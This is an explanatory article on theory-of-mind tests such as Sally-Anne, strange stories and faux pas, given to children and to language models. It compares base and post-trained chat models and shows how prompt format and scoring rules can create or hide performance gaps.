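# Theory-of-mind tests on language models before and after post-training: false belief, strange stories and faux pas

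## What do the tests ask, and what is a matched pair of models?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to people, and to explain or predict their behaviour from those states. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 research on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists soon began studying the same ability in children. They usually test it with a short story followed by a question. Someone who follows only the facts of the story will answer differently from someone who also follows the characters' mental states.

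Because the stories are text, researchers can also give them to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of these models come in two versions. A base model has learned only to predict text. Further training, collectively called post-training, turns it into a chat model that answers requests (many papers call this version "instruct"). If the two versions score differently on a theory-of-mind test, the difference could indicate how much of the ability comes from reading text and how much from learning to respond to people. It could also come from how the researchers asked the question.

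### First-order false belief

Most tests use false beliefs so that predicting what someone will do requires considering what they believe. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person comes in, an onlooker can predict that the person will look in the basket just because the chocolate is there. Considering the person's belief leads to a different prediction only when that belief is false. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on Premack and Woodruff.

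Wimmer and Perner turned this into a children's test in 1983. Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look for it when he comes home? The correct answer is the blue cupboard, and the common error is to say the green one, where the chocolate is.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the story and acted it out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look (the basket), followed by two control questions: where the marble really is, and where it was at the beginning. A child who answers both control questions correctly but says Sally will look in the box has followed the events and is wrong only about where Sally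 will look. All 16 autistic children who failed made this error. Later researchers added a true-belief control, in which the character sees the object move, so the correct answer is its new location.

The original studies differ on the age at which children pass. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that in Wimmer and Perner's study, none of the children aged three to four chose the blue cupboard, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. In Baron-Cohen and colleagues' study, 23 of the 27 typically developing children passed, although their mean age was only four years and five months.

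Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) give a firmer estimate in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, which pooled 178 studies. In their main analysis, children reached 50% correct at about 44 months, which is also the rate expected from guessing between two places. Up to about 41 months, children scored reliably below chance because they kept choosing the object's real location. From about 48 months, they scored reliably above chance. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grew by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, from 1 at 44 months to 2.94 at 56 months, or 74.6% correct. "Children pass at four" is shorthand for this gradual improvement. It made no significant difference whether the experimenter asked where the character would look, or what he would think, say or know.

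Passing also takes abilities that aren't specific to reasoning about minds. Bloom and German point out that the child must follow two characters through a narrative, remember both the old and the new location, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. The child must also override the useful assumption that people act in ways that get them what they want. Three-year-olds fail some tasks that have the same structure but don't involve beliefs, such as saying what a photograph depicts after the scene has changed. Bloom and German conclude that success on a false-belief task is informative but failure need not be. Their argument concerned children and animals, but it applies at least as strongly to a base model, which may fail because it does not treat the question as something to answer.

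Passing is also hard to interpret when there are only two places to choose from. Fabricius and his team added a third, empty box to the Maxi story. Neuroscience News reports in *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* that young children then named the original box half the time and the never-used box the other half. A child would answer this way if they understood that Maxi will be wrong but had no idea where he thinks the chocolate is. With two boxes the same child passes, because only one wrong box is available. On this reading, real understanding arrives at six or seven. The 1985 study is hard to square with that, however. In its second trial the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, so a child who merely ruled out the pocket still had to guess between two places, yet 85% of the typical children passed both trials.

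### Beliefs about beliefs

In a second-order false-belief story, one character is wrong about what another character believes. Perner and Wimmer published the standard item in 1985, and *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) uses the following version. Sally and Anne are in a park, where an ice-cream van stands by the fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet. The ice-cream man tells Sally he is moving to the swings. He then meets Anne on the way and tells her too, but Sally doesn't know this. Sally goes to Anne's house, where Anne's mother says that Anne has left to buy ice cream. The test question is "Where does Sally think Anne has gone?"

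The correct answer is the fountain, because Sally does not know that Anne has heard about the move. The tempting answer is the swings, because the van is there and both Sally and Anne know it. Answering correctly requires keeping track of Sally's outdated belief about what Anne thinks.

This story takes more memory and language skill to follow than the Sally-Anne story. The reader has to keep apart two conversations, each with its own listener, and the question places one mental state inside another. The abstract of *Recognition of faux pas by normally developing children* (1999) gives a single age range, four to six years, for traditional first- and second-order false-belief tests. The meta-analysis gives a much more precise figure for first-order stories.

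### Strange stories and faux pas

Some autistic people pass both kinds of false-belief test but still have great difficulty in social life. One suspicion was that they had worked out a strategy for the test that did not work in ordinary situations. Happé (1994), in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, therefore wrote 24 "strange stories", two for each of twelve types of everyday remark that are not literally true, such as lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs.

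One example is a story about a white lie, in the version van Duijn and colleagues describe. A girl hopes for a rabbit at Christmas. Her present comes in a box big enough for one, but she finds a pile of books inside. She says she is really happy with it. Is what she says true, and why does she say it? The correct answers are that it isn't true and that she says it to spare her parents' feelings.

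The first question is easy. All but 10 of the people Happé tested, including children, answered it correctly at the first attempt for all 24 stories. The "why" question is harder, and an answer can fail by getting the facts wrong or by naming a motive that does not suit the situation. In another story, Anna breaks a vase and tells her mother that the dog did it. The answer "Anna was just joking" counts as wrong, even though it uses the right kind of vocabulary. Happé's able autistic participants explained the remarks in terms of thoughts and feelings about as often as the comparison groups did, but the ones they named fit the story less often. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, found the same pattern in adults with autism or Asperger syndrome.

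There is no single age at which children pass the strange stories test, because the result is a total over many stories. Happé's 26 typically developing children were between six and nine years old and had already passed first- and second-order false-belief tasks. *Predictors and Moderators of Spontaneous Pretend Play in Children*, a study that used ten of the stories, gives the test's working age range as five to twelve. Children need to understand motives, know some social conventions (such as thanking people for unwanted presents), and have enough language to explain their reasoning. A scorer must then judge each explanation. Happé marked them right or wrong, while *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, also describes a scale of 0 to 2 points, with one point for a partial explanation.

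A faux pas is a remark that unintentionally offends or embarrasses someone because the speaker does not know or has forgotten an important fact. In an invented story of the usual type, Omar has cut his sister's hair at home. A neighbour drops in, assumes that a salon did it, and says in front of both of them that the hairdresser should give the money back.

After such a story Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, put four questions:

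1. Did someone say something that they should not have said? (Yes.)
2. What was it? (That the hairdresser ought to give the money back.)
3. A question about the events of the story, here: who cut the sister's hair? (Omar.)
4. Did the speaker know the awkward fact, here that Omar had done it? (No.)

Under the original rules, a person passes the story only by answering all four questions correctly. Strachan and colleagues were mainly interested in the fourth, partly because several adults had missed the first by saying that nobody had done anything wrong, since the speaker had forgotten. These people understood the speaker's state of mind but were unwilling to blame him, so the test also measures views about politeness and fault. *Toward workforce integration*, a study of autistic young adults on a vocational course, used one of the longer versions, with eight questions per story, including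 one about the feelings of the people involved.

In a story with a faux pas, the correct answer to the first question is always "yes" and to the fourth always "no". A person or program that always gives these answers would get both right without reading the story. The children's version by Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999), the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)*, therefore has ten control stories without a faux pas as well as ten with one. It is intended for children aged seven to eleven. In tests of groups aged seven, nine and eleven, detection improved with age, and girls did better than boys.

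### From pretraining to a chat model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in making a language model. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over the whole text, the procedure aims to minimise the sum of −log p(token | all earlier tokens). Nobody labels beliefs or lies in the text, so if the model gets better at predicting what a deceived character does next, it has learned this from stories that contain deceived characters.

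Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. A completion prompt, which ends in an unfinished sentence such as "Sally will look for the ball in the", suits it better than a question prompt, which ends in a question such as "Where will Sally look for the ball?" The most likely continuation of a question may be an answer, but it may also be another question, as on an exam paper, or more of the story.

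Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to predict the replies token by token, as in pretraining. The model mainly learns the form of a reply, which is to answer the request and then stop. The examples follow a fixed layout called the chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin.

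In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, rank several replies to the same request. In the older method, these rankings train a second model to predict the score a person would give, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this stage. Both methods move the model towards what raters like, which includes helpfulness, tone and a sensible guess at what the user wanted.

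Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This favours responses that work through the problem at length. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained further in this way, so that it writes intermediate steps before it answers.

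Any of these stages might affect a false-belief score. Supervised fine-tuning might do so only by teaching the model to answer questions. Preference training could have a deeper effect, since van Duijn and colleagues suggest that it rewards cooperative communication, which requires attention to what the other person knows and wants. The stages are hard to separate because developers combine them differently. Among the families that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, the K2-V2 chat model had only supervised fine-tuning, the Llama 3 chat models also had direct preference optimisation, and OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had both, plus reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Averaging over these families combines the effects of different training methods, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret their results as the cumulative effect of everything after pretraining.

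### The matched pair and the two-by-two comparison

A matched pair is a base model and the chat model that its developers made from the same pretrained weights, such as Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-instruct. The two have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so if one does better under identical conditions, the reason must be post-training. Comparing BLOOM, a base model, with GPT-4, a chat model from another company, doesn't support that conclusion, because GPT-4 is probably much larger and its developers trained it on different text.

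Matching the models is half of the work. The researcher must also put the items to both models in the same form, and since there are two natural forms, a full comparison has four cells:

| | Completion prompt ("Sally will look for the ball in the") | Question prompt ("Where will Sally look for the ball?") |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | A | B |
| **Chat model** | C | D |

Each letter stands for the share of correct answers. The differences within a column measure the effect of post-training with the form of the item held fixed, C − A for completions and D − B for questions. The differences within a row measure the effect of the form, B − A for the base model and D − C for the chat model. The effect of post-training can differ between the two forms. For example, if post-training mainly teaches a model to answer questions, D − B will be large and C − A close to zero.

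Many researchers have given each model the form it handles best. Van Duijn and colleagues put the false-belief and strange stories to base models as completions and to chat models as questions, on the reasonable ground that base models continue a prompt and do not follow instructions. But this fills only the diagonal of the table, cells A and D, and the difference between those two cells is a sum:

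D − A = (D − B) + (B − A)

The first bracket is the effect of post-training on question prompts. The second is the effect of switching the base model from completions to questions, which does not involve post-training. The two effects can't be worked out from their total alone. The next table gives invented percentages for three imaginary matched pairs with the same diagonal.

| Invented pair | A: base, completion | B: base, question | C: chat, completion | D: chat, question |
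|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Second | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Third | 60 | 35 | 62 | 80 |

A researcher who measured only A and D would report that post-training added 20 points in all three cases. That is correct only for the first pair, where the gain is 20 on both completions and questions. In the second pair the gain is zero, because both models score 60 on completions and 80 on questions. In the third, post-training adds 2 points on completions and 45 on questions.

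The third pair is probably the most realistic, and it can be read in two ways. For someone who wants to use the model by asking it questions, the gain is 45 points. But the base model already scored 60% on completions, so someone who wants to know whether post-training improved the tracking of beliefs will conclude that most of the ability was already there and the question prompt failed to bring it out. This kind of difference, which disappears when the weaker model gets the item in a form that suits it, is called an elicitation gap.

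The diagonal difference can also hide a real gain. Suppose a base model scores 75% on completions, and its chat version scores 90% on completions but only 75% on questions, because it tends to hedge there and hedged answers get no credit. The diagonal difference is then zero, although post-training raised the completion score by 15 points.

Researchers with access to both models can fill all four cells. A chat model still assigns probabilities to the next token and can finish a sentence about Sally, and a base model can receive a question followed by "Answer:". All four cells must also be scored the same way, because checking which of two fixed answers the model gives the higher probability can produce a different score from marking the text it writes.

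## How did base and chat models compare with children aged 7 to 10?

In late spring 2023, van Duijn and colleagues at Leiden University gave theory-of-mind tests to four base models, seven chat models and 73 schoolchildren. They concluded that base models mostly can't solve such tasks and that the strongest chat models often do better than children. The models are now old, and only one of the seven chat models was clearly tested alongside its own base model.

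### Models, children and tests

The base models were Falcon-7B, LLaMA-30B, BLOOM and davinci (OpenAI's original GPT-3). The chat models were Falcon-7B-instruct, Flan-T5, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM2, PaLM2-chat and GPT-4. The team set the randomness of the output to zero, or as close as each model allowed, and put every question in a fresh prompt so that a model could not learn from earlier questions.

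The children came from one Dutch and one international school in the south-west of the Netherlands. The 37 seven- and eight-year-olds took the first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and seven strange stories, ordered by difficulty from a lie to a double bluff. The 36 nine- and ten-year-olds took only the Imposing Memory test, whose questions cover mental states nested several levels deep.

This last test has two long stories, each followed by true/false statements. In one, Sam is new in town and asks his classmate Helen where he can buy stamps. She sends him to the wrong place, and he wonders whether she was playing a prank or was confused herself. Ten of the statements are about mental states, for example that Helen thought Sam did not believe she knew where the shop was. Another twelve combine a similar number of facts from the stories, to test how much of the difficulty comes from length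 alone.

Sally-Anne and the strange stories are old and widely published, so models may have been trained on them. The team therefore used three versions of each. The first was the original, the second changed only surface details such as names and objects, and the third was a new story with the same kind of false belief or non-literal remark. That made three stories for each order of false belief. The Imposing Memory test needed no rewriting because nobody had published this version. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gave the tests to newer models, and nearly all their Sally-Anne answers were correct.

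A correct answer to a Sally-Anne question or a strange story earned one point. The participant then had to explain the answer, and two expert raters agreed on a mark from 0 to 2 for the explanation. Dividing the total by three gave a score between 0 and 1, so a participant who named the right place but gave no explanation got 0.33. The true/false statements were worth one point each and needed no explanation.

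The paper graphs the models' scores with a dashed line for the children's average, and the text mostly describes the scores as above or below that line. The individual scores and ratings are in the team's open online repository.

### Sally-Anne

Three of the four base models (BLOOM, davinci and LLaMA-30B) scored above the children on first-order false belief, so base models did not generally fail this test. Four of the seven chat models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM2 and PaLM2-chat) also scored above the children, by a wide margin. The smallest models, the two Falcons and Flan-T5, tended to do worse.

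Unlike the other large chat models, text-davinci-003 scored consistently low. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported better results for GPT-3. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because he used completion prompts, while they used questions.

Second-order false belief was much harder. On average across the three versions, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo stayed above the children. The other chat models scored at child level or below, as did the three base models that had beaten the children on the first-order stories. On the new story, even GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo fell well below the children's average of 0.225. With one story per version, the lowest score above zero is 0.33, so both must have scored zero on the new story, and their lead came entirely from the published story and its close copy.

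Van Duijn and colleagues take this as an early sign that success on these tasks does not carry over well to unfamiliar situations. That fits the pattern, but a single story is weak evidence. The story may have been confusing for reasons unrelated to nested beliefs. The paper also describes the rewritten versions only as tests for the models, so there is no child score to show how hard the new story was.

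### Strange stories

The children's scores fell as the strange stories became harder, while most models' scores fell less, so nearly every model overtook the children at some point in the series. The base models scored below the children on most items and above them on the hardest ones, except for Falcon-7B, which never scored above them. When a base model beats children on double bluff but not on a simple lie, this probably reflects the drop in the children's scores rather than a better understanding of double bluff.

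The chat models did better on these stories than on Sally-Anne. GPT-4 was close to perfect throughout. GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 scored about as well as the children on the early items and well above them on the later ones. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, outscored both versions of the far larger PaLM2 on the more difficult stories. Rewriting the stories made almost no difference to the large chat models' scores and little to those of most base models, but Flan-T5 and Falcon-7B-instruct scored much lower on the rewritten versions.

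The good result for text-davinci-003 agrees with an earlier comparison. Van Duijn, de Valk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, compared that model with children aged 5 to 12 on strange stories and a test of nested mental states. It did quite well overall and made more errors on irony, sarcasm and nested mental states, much as the children did. A general inability to answer questions about stories therefore can't explain its poor results on Sally-Anne.

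Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that strange stories may suit language models better than Sally-Anne because books and online forums are full of jokes, sarcasm and misunderstandings, whereas Sally-Anne requires reasoning about how people act in a physical situation, which models have less chance to learn from text. The team accept that this explanation should also apply to base models, which were trained on the same kinds of text. They say the test format may have hidden what base models know, even with prompts adapted to them.

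The marking scheme makes this plausible. A base model might be able to identify that the girl is lying to spare her parents' feelings and finish the sentence correctly, but then lose two of the three points by drifting into other text instead of giving a reason. However, the team compared closed and open questions across all the tests and found that the same models did badly on both. Poor explanations alone are therefore unlikely to account for the low scores, though an unsuitable format could have lowered both.

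### The Imposing Memory test

The nine- and ten-year-olds scored clearly lower on statements with two levels of mental states than on those with one, and their scores stayed low at higher levels. On the factual statements they scored above 0.85 at every level except the fourth, where one question seems to have confused them. They therefore struggled with the nesting of mental states and not simply with length.

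All four base models scored below child level on both kinds of statement. Checking a factual statement, such as whether Sam was looking for stamps, does not involve anyone's beliefs. A base model that gets such facts wrong is having trouble with the task as a whole, so its errors on the mental-state statements are weak evidence about its theory of mind. Van Duijn and colleagues suspect that the trouble came from the length of the prompts, which was greatest on this test.

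Nearly all the chat models also scored below the children. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the two that had stayed above child level on second-order Sally-Anne, scored lowest of the chat models. GPT-4 was the exception and did well at every level. According to the paper, it stayed above the children after the second level of nesting, but according to the reprint in Bram van Dijk's doctoral thesis, van Dijk (2025), *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, it did so after the first.

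BLOOM, davinci and Flan-T5 improved as the nesting got deeper, and Flan-T5 reached the children's level at the deepest level of nesting. This is weak evidence that the models can reason about complex mental states, because the test had only ten mental-state statements across five levels, or about two per level. With so few items, a model that tends to answer "true" or "false" can score higher or lower by chance.

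### Who reached child level overall?

The study's best-known result comes from each model's average score across the tests. No base model reached the children's average, while GPT-4 scored well above it. In a 2024 summary, van Duijn and colleagues name GPT-3.5-turbo as the other model whose average exceeded the children's. Van Dijk also lists PaLM2-chat among the models at or above child level. On either count, most of the chat models also scored below the children.

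The children's overall average combines the younger group's scores on Sally-Anne and the strange stories with the older group's scores on the Imposing Memory test, so it does not describe any actual group of children. The two groups also took their tests under different conditions, which affected how high a score a model had to reach on each test.

### What does "above child level" mean?

The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged 0.45 on first-order Sally-Anne and 0.225 on second-order. These scores are lower than the 86% pass rate among six- to nine-year-olds on Wimmer and Perner's test, but this test also demanded other skills. The children read the stories on a screen and typed their answers into empty boxes, which takes reading, spelling and patience as well as an understanding of the characters' beliefs. They also had to give a reason, which children did not need to do to pass Wimmer and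 Perner's test.

The children's scores depend a lot on the reasons they gave. If 86% of the Leiden group had named the right place, that alone would give an average of 0.29. To reach the 0.45 that the team found, they would then need an average of about half a point out of two for their reasons. A class in which nearly everyone knows where Sally will look, but few can type out a proper explanation, would therefore score about 0.45.

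The children scored lower still on second-order false belief, at 0.225. Naming the right place without giving a reason earns 0.33, so a model could beat the children with very little evidence of understanding second-order false belief. Guessing at random between the fountain and the swings, without ever giving a reason, would average 0.17. On first-order false belief, a model needed slightly more evidence to beat the children, because naming the right place without an explanation still left it below their score of 0.45.

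The test format was easier for the older children, who heard the Imposing Memory stories read aloud, saw drawings, could reread the text, and only had to press yes or no. Three of the four base models beat the children on first-order Sally-Anne, where having to type and explain answers had lowered the children's scores, but none beat them on the Imposing Memory test, where the children had the most help. Some of the change in how the models compared with the children must come from differences in the children's performance.

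Van Duijn and colleagues say that they did not present the tests to the children in the best way, and that they wanted the children as a reference for the models. They don't claim that a model with a high score has theory of mind as people do. Decades of research link children's results on such tests to their social abilities outside the tests, but in 2023 nobody had established a similar link for language models.

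### How closely were the models matched?

The table lists the eleven models with the sizes given in the paper. The sizes for PaLM2 and GPT-4 are estimates because Google and OpenAI had not disclosed the actual figures.

| Model | Group in the study | Weights (billions) | Counterpart in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Base | 7 | Falcon-7B-instruct |
| LLaMA-30B | Base | 30 | None |
| davinci | Base | 175 | None (see below) |
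| BLOOM | Base | 176 | None |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | Chat | 7 | Falcon-7B |
| Flan-T5 | Chat | 11 | None |
| text-davinci-003 | Chat | 175 | None (see below) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Chat | 175 | None |
| PaLM2 | Chat | 175–340 | No base model |
| PaLM2-chat | Chat | 175–340 | No base model |
| GPT-4 | Chat | over 340 | None |

Davinci and text-davinci-003 have different lineages, so they are not a second matched pair, although their names are similar, their listed sizes are the same, and the paper calls the chat model "GPT-3". A Microsoft moderator explained the lineage from OpenAI's model index in reply to a forum question by Machida (2023), *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* According to the index, text-davinci-003 was an improvement on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on code-davinci-002, a base model from the later GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had trained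 that series on a mixture of text and code.

A difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 could therefore come from pretraining as easily as from post-training. Comparing davinci with GPT-3.5-turbo has the same problem, because GPT-3.5-turbo also belongs to the later series. A closer match would have been text-davinci-001, an earlier instruction-following model from the GPT-3 generation. The comparison can no longer be repeated because OpenAI withdrew all three davinci models on 4 January 2024. The replacement described on OpenAI's *davinci-002* page is a different base model.

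The study counts both PaLM2 models as chat models, so the difference between them can reflect the kind or amount of post-training but not its absence. GPT-4 had no base model in the study and was probably the largest of the eleven models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the models that beat the children as both the largest and the most heavily instruction-tuned, and the study's design can't separate the effects of size and instruction-tuning. Size can't fully explain the results, though, because Flan-T5, a small model, did well on strange stories.

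The Falcon models' results do not fit the overall pattern. Falcon-7B-instruct failed every second-order Sally-Anne question, while Falcon-7B was the only model that did not fall below child level on the new second-order story, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Falcon-7B-instruct seems to have done better than Falcon-7B on the strange stories, because the paper identifies Falcon-7B as the only model that never outperformed the children. Post-training apparently helped on the strange stories and hurt on second-order false belief, but both models were small and weak on both tests.

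### Unequal prompts

Even the Falcon comparison is confounded, because Van Duijn and colleagues gave base and chat models prompts that differed in three ways.

First, on Sally-Anne and the strange stories, base models completed text while chat models answered questions, so neither type was tested in the other's format.

Second, on Sally-Anne the base models received the correct answer before they were asked for a reason. The team had planned to insert the place the model itself had named, as they did for the chat models, but base models went off topic so often that the resulting prompts made no sense. The change gave base models a considerable advantage. A base model that sent Sally to the wrong place was then told she would look in the box, and could still earn two of the three points by explaining why, whereas a chat model that made the same mistake had to justify its own wrong answer.

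Falcon-7B needed only one point out of three to beat the children on the new second-order story, and it may have earned that point with a half-adequate reason for an answer that the researchers had supplied. Falcon-7B-instruct had no such help. The base model's better result is therefore poor evidence that post-training damages the tracking of nested beliefs.

On the Imposing Memory test, the base models saw two worked examples and the chat models saw none. The team added a trivial fact to the story, such as the colour of Helen's jumper, and showed the model a statement about that fact, with the correct answer in square brackets. This got nearly all the base models' replies into the required format.

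Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the adapted prompts made no difference, since the inserted answers and the examples favoured the base models, which still failed to reach child level. This is true of the overall ranking, but the base models may have been capable of more. The team considered giving them worked examples on the other tests too, but decided against it because completion prompts already produced answers in the right form. They wanted the prompts to stay close to the children's questionnaire, and say that they did not design them to get the highest possible scores. This is sensible for a comparison with children, but it leaves open how well a base model could do with a prompt designed to suit it.

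### What might instruction tuning add?

To explain the gap, Van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. They suggest that instruction tuning (their term for post-training) then teaches a model to keep to the form of a conversation and to use what it knows at the right moment.

One hypothesis is that post-training raises theory-of-mind scores because it rewards cooperative communication, much as people are rewarded when they learn to communicate. A child who considers what a listener knows and wants is understood and gets a friendly response, while one who doesn't may be left out. Post-training similarly rewards replies that suit the person asking. Under this hypothesis, that reward strengthens a model's ability to coordinate with another perspective, which the tests also require.

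The argument moves quickly from the user's perspective to Sally's. The person who rates a reply cares whether the model has understood the user, but the test question is about Sally. A model's score could rise because it got better at recognising that the tester wants the name of a place and a short reason, with no change in how it tracks what Sally believes. The team's remark that the format may hide what base models know points to this more modest effect, whereas the comparison with human development suggests a deeper change.

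The 2023 results give the deeper version little support. Flan-T5 did well on the strange stories, although Google had tuned it on example tasks with fixed answers, without human ratings of its replies. The low Sally-Anne scores of text-davinci-003 also count against the deeper version, since a general gain in perspective-taking should have raised them. Neither case refutes the hypothesis, because the study didn't include either model's base model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, whose team includes two members of the 2023 group, returned to the question in 2026 with 17 models whose weights anyone can download.

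## How can prompting and scoring create or hide a gap?

In 2023, two research groups tested the same OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on false belief. Kosinski found that it solved 90% of his tasks, while van Duijn and colleagues found it consistently weak on Sally-Anne tests. The difference must come from the stories, the prompts or the scoring. Prompting and scoring can also create a gap between a base model and its chat version when both follow the characters' beliefs equally well, or hide a real gap between them.

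### The form of the item

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) prints one of its stories in three forms. David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine.

The first form is a plain completion prompt that ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct next word is "garage". The second form puts the same unfinished sentence in the chat template as the user's message, so the model has to begin its answer at the start of the assistant's turn. The third form also uses the chat template, but the user's message ends with the question "Where does David think the wine is?", and the researchers begin the assistant's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the".

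A base model does best with the first form, less well with a bare question, and even worse with the template. The template's special tokens are rare or absent in most pretraining text, so the model has learned little about what follows them.

A chat model's preferences are roughly the reverse, because post-training rewarded it for answering questions inside the template. The second form is still awkward, because a chat model would probably open its turn with "David thinks" or "The wine". The probability of "garage" as the first word may therefore be tiny even if the model followed the story well. The third form solves this by supplying the opening, but the model is then completing a sentence again, so this form measures only part of what happens when someone asks a chat model a question and reads the reply. Moving from the first form to the third raised the accuracy of 21 chat models by only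 about three percentage points on average.

Worked examples can also help by showing the model what an answer should look like, as when van Duijn and colleagues taught base models to reply "[correct]" or "[incorrect]". This mostly helps base models, since a chat model can usually follow an instruction about format. Examples that also spell out the reasoning supply a method, which may help either kind of model. Such procedures have a large effect on base models' scores for beliefs about beliefs.

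### Completions and open questions on GPT-3

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's models on 40 false-belief tasks. Davinci-001 solved about 40%, davinci-002 70%, davinci-003 90% and GPT-4 95%. He compared the first three models' performance with that of children aged three and a half, six and seven, respectively. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 had both gone through post-training, so the rise in scores is not a progression from base model to chat model.

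Kosinski's prompts were unfinished sentences such as "John will look for the cat in the". He explains in the revised paper, Kosinski (2023), *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, that he had hundreds of thousands of responses to mark and wanted to score each one by its first word. If a model is asked what is in a bag, it may reply "Popcorn", "The bag contains popcorn" or "There is popcorn in the bag", and a program has to recognise all of these as the same answer. He put "Complete the following story:" before the prompts for models built to answer questions, but not for the others.

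Van Duijn and colleagues attribute their lower scores to their open questions. That's a reasonable guess, but neither team tested it by giving the model the same stories in both forms. It would also be surprising for open questions to lower the scores, because questions ought to suit a post-trained model.

The marking differed at least as much as the prompts, because Kosinski required only a one-word answer, with no explanation. A model that always predicted correctly where Sally would look, but never explained why, would have scored 0.33 under the Leiden study's marking and close to 100% under Kosinski's.

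Kosinski's revisions to his tasks show how much a score can change while the model and the kind of prompt stay the same. After critics pointed out weaknesses in his stories, he rewrote them, and davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60%. When he then added true-belief controls, the score fell to 20%. Each task in the final version has a false-belief story, three controls and a reversed copy of all four, in which the two locations (or a container's label and its contents) are swapped. Two prompts follow each story, one about the facts and one about the belief. A model solves the task only if it gets all 16 prompts right.

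Suppose a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task, answers each one correctly with probability p, and makes independent errors. It then solves a share p¹⁶ of the tasks, which is 19% at p = 0.90 and 72% at p = 0.98. These shares happen to be close to the final scores of davinci-003 (20%) and GPT-4 (75%), which the 2024 journal version also reports. Real errors cluster, so we can't infer from this calculation how many prompts either model got right. But it shows that all-or-nothing scoring can turn an eight-point difference in accuracy per prompt into a difference of more than fifty points in tasks solved.

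The controls were still useful because, without them, a model could pass by assuming that the character is always wrong. But the stricter scoring changed the meaning of the comparison with children. Davinci-003 matched seven-year-olds under the first rule and fell below the average three-year-old under the last, although the children used for that average had not faced 16 prompts per task. Kosinski says that his rule is stricter than those typical of human studies.

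The conflicting results for text-davinci-003 are poor evidence for the effect of completions alone, because the studies also differed in their stories, pass rules and credit for explanations.

### Which GPT models gained from worked examples?

A better test holds the stories and the marking fixed and changes only the prompt. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) did this with four OpenAI models. It used 16 short stories, mostly about beliefs, and ran each one 20 times per model, restarting the model each time. In one story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and puts them back under the bed instead. The model then has to answer whether Sarah assumes that the shoes are under her dress.

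Each story came with four prompts:

1. the story and the question alone;
2. the same, with the answer begun as "Let's think step by step";
3. two other stories with their questions answered and the reasoning written out, followed by the test story;
4. the two worked examples and the step-by-step phrase together.

The table compares the first prompt with the fourth. The scores for the first prompt are approximate because they are derived from the gains and differences that Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey report. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the older form of preference training.

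| Model | Post-training | Question alone | Examples and step-by-step phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 68% | No gain |
| Davinci-3 | The same, plus reinforcement learning from human feedback | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Both, plus tuning for conversation | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Mostly undisclosed, includes human feedback | 79% | 100% |

Human participants scored 87%.

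A different prompt can change the apparent direction of a training effect. With the question alone, the score falls from Davinci-2 to Davinci-3 and again to GPT-3.5-turbo, as if preference training harmed theory of mind. With examples in the prompt, the order of the three models reverses. The comparison is not between matched pairs, however, and none of the four models is a base model.

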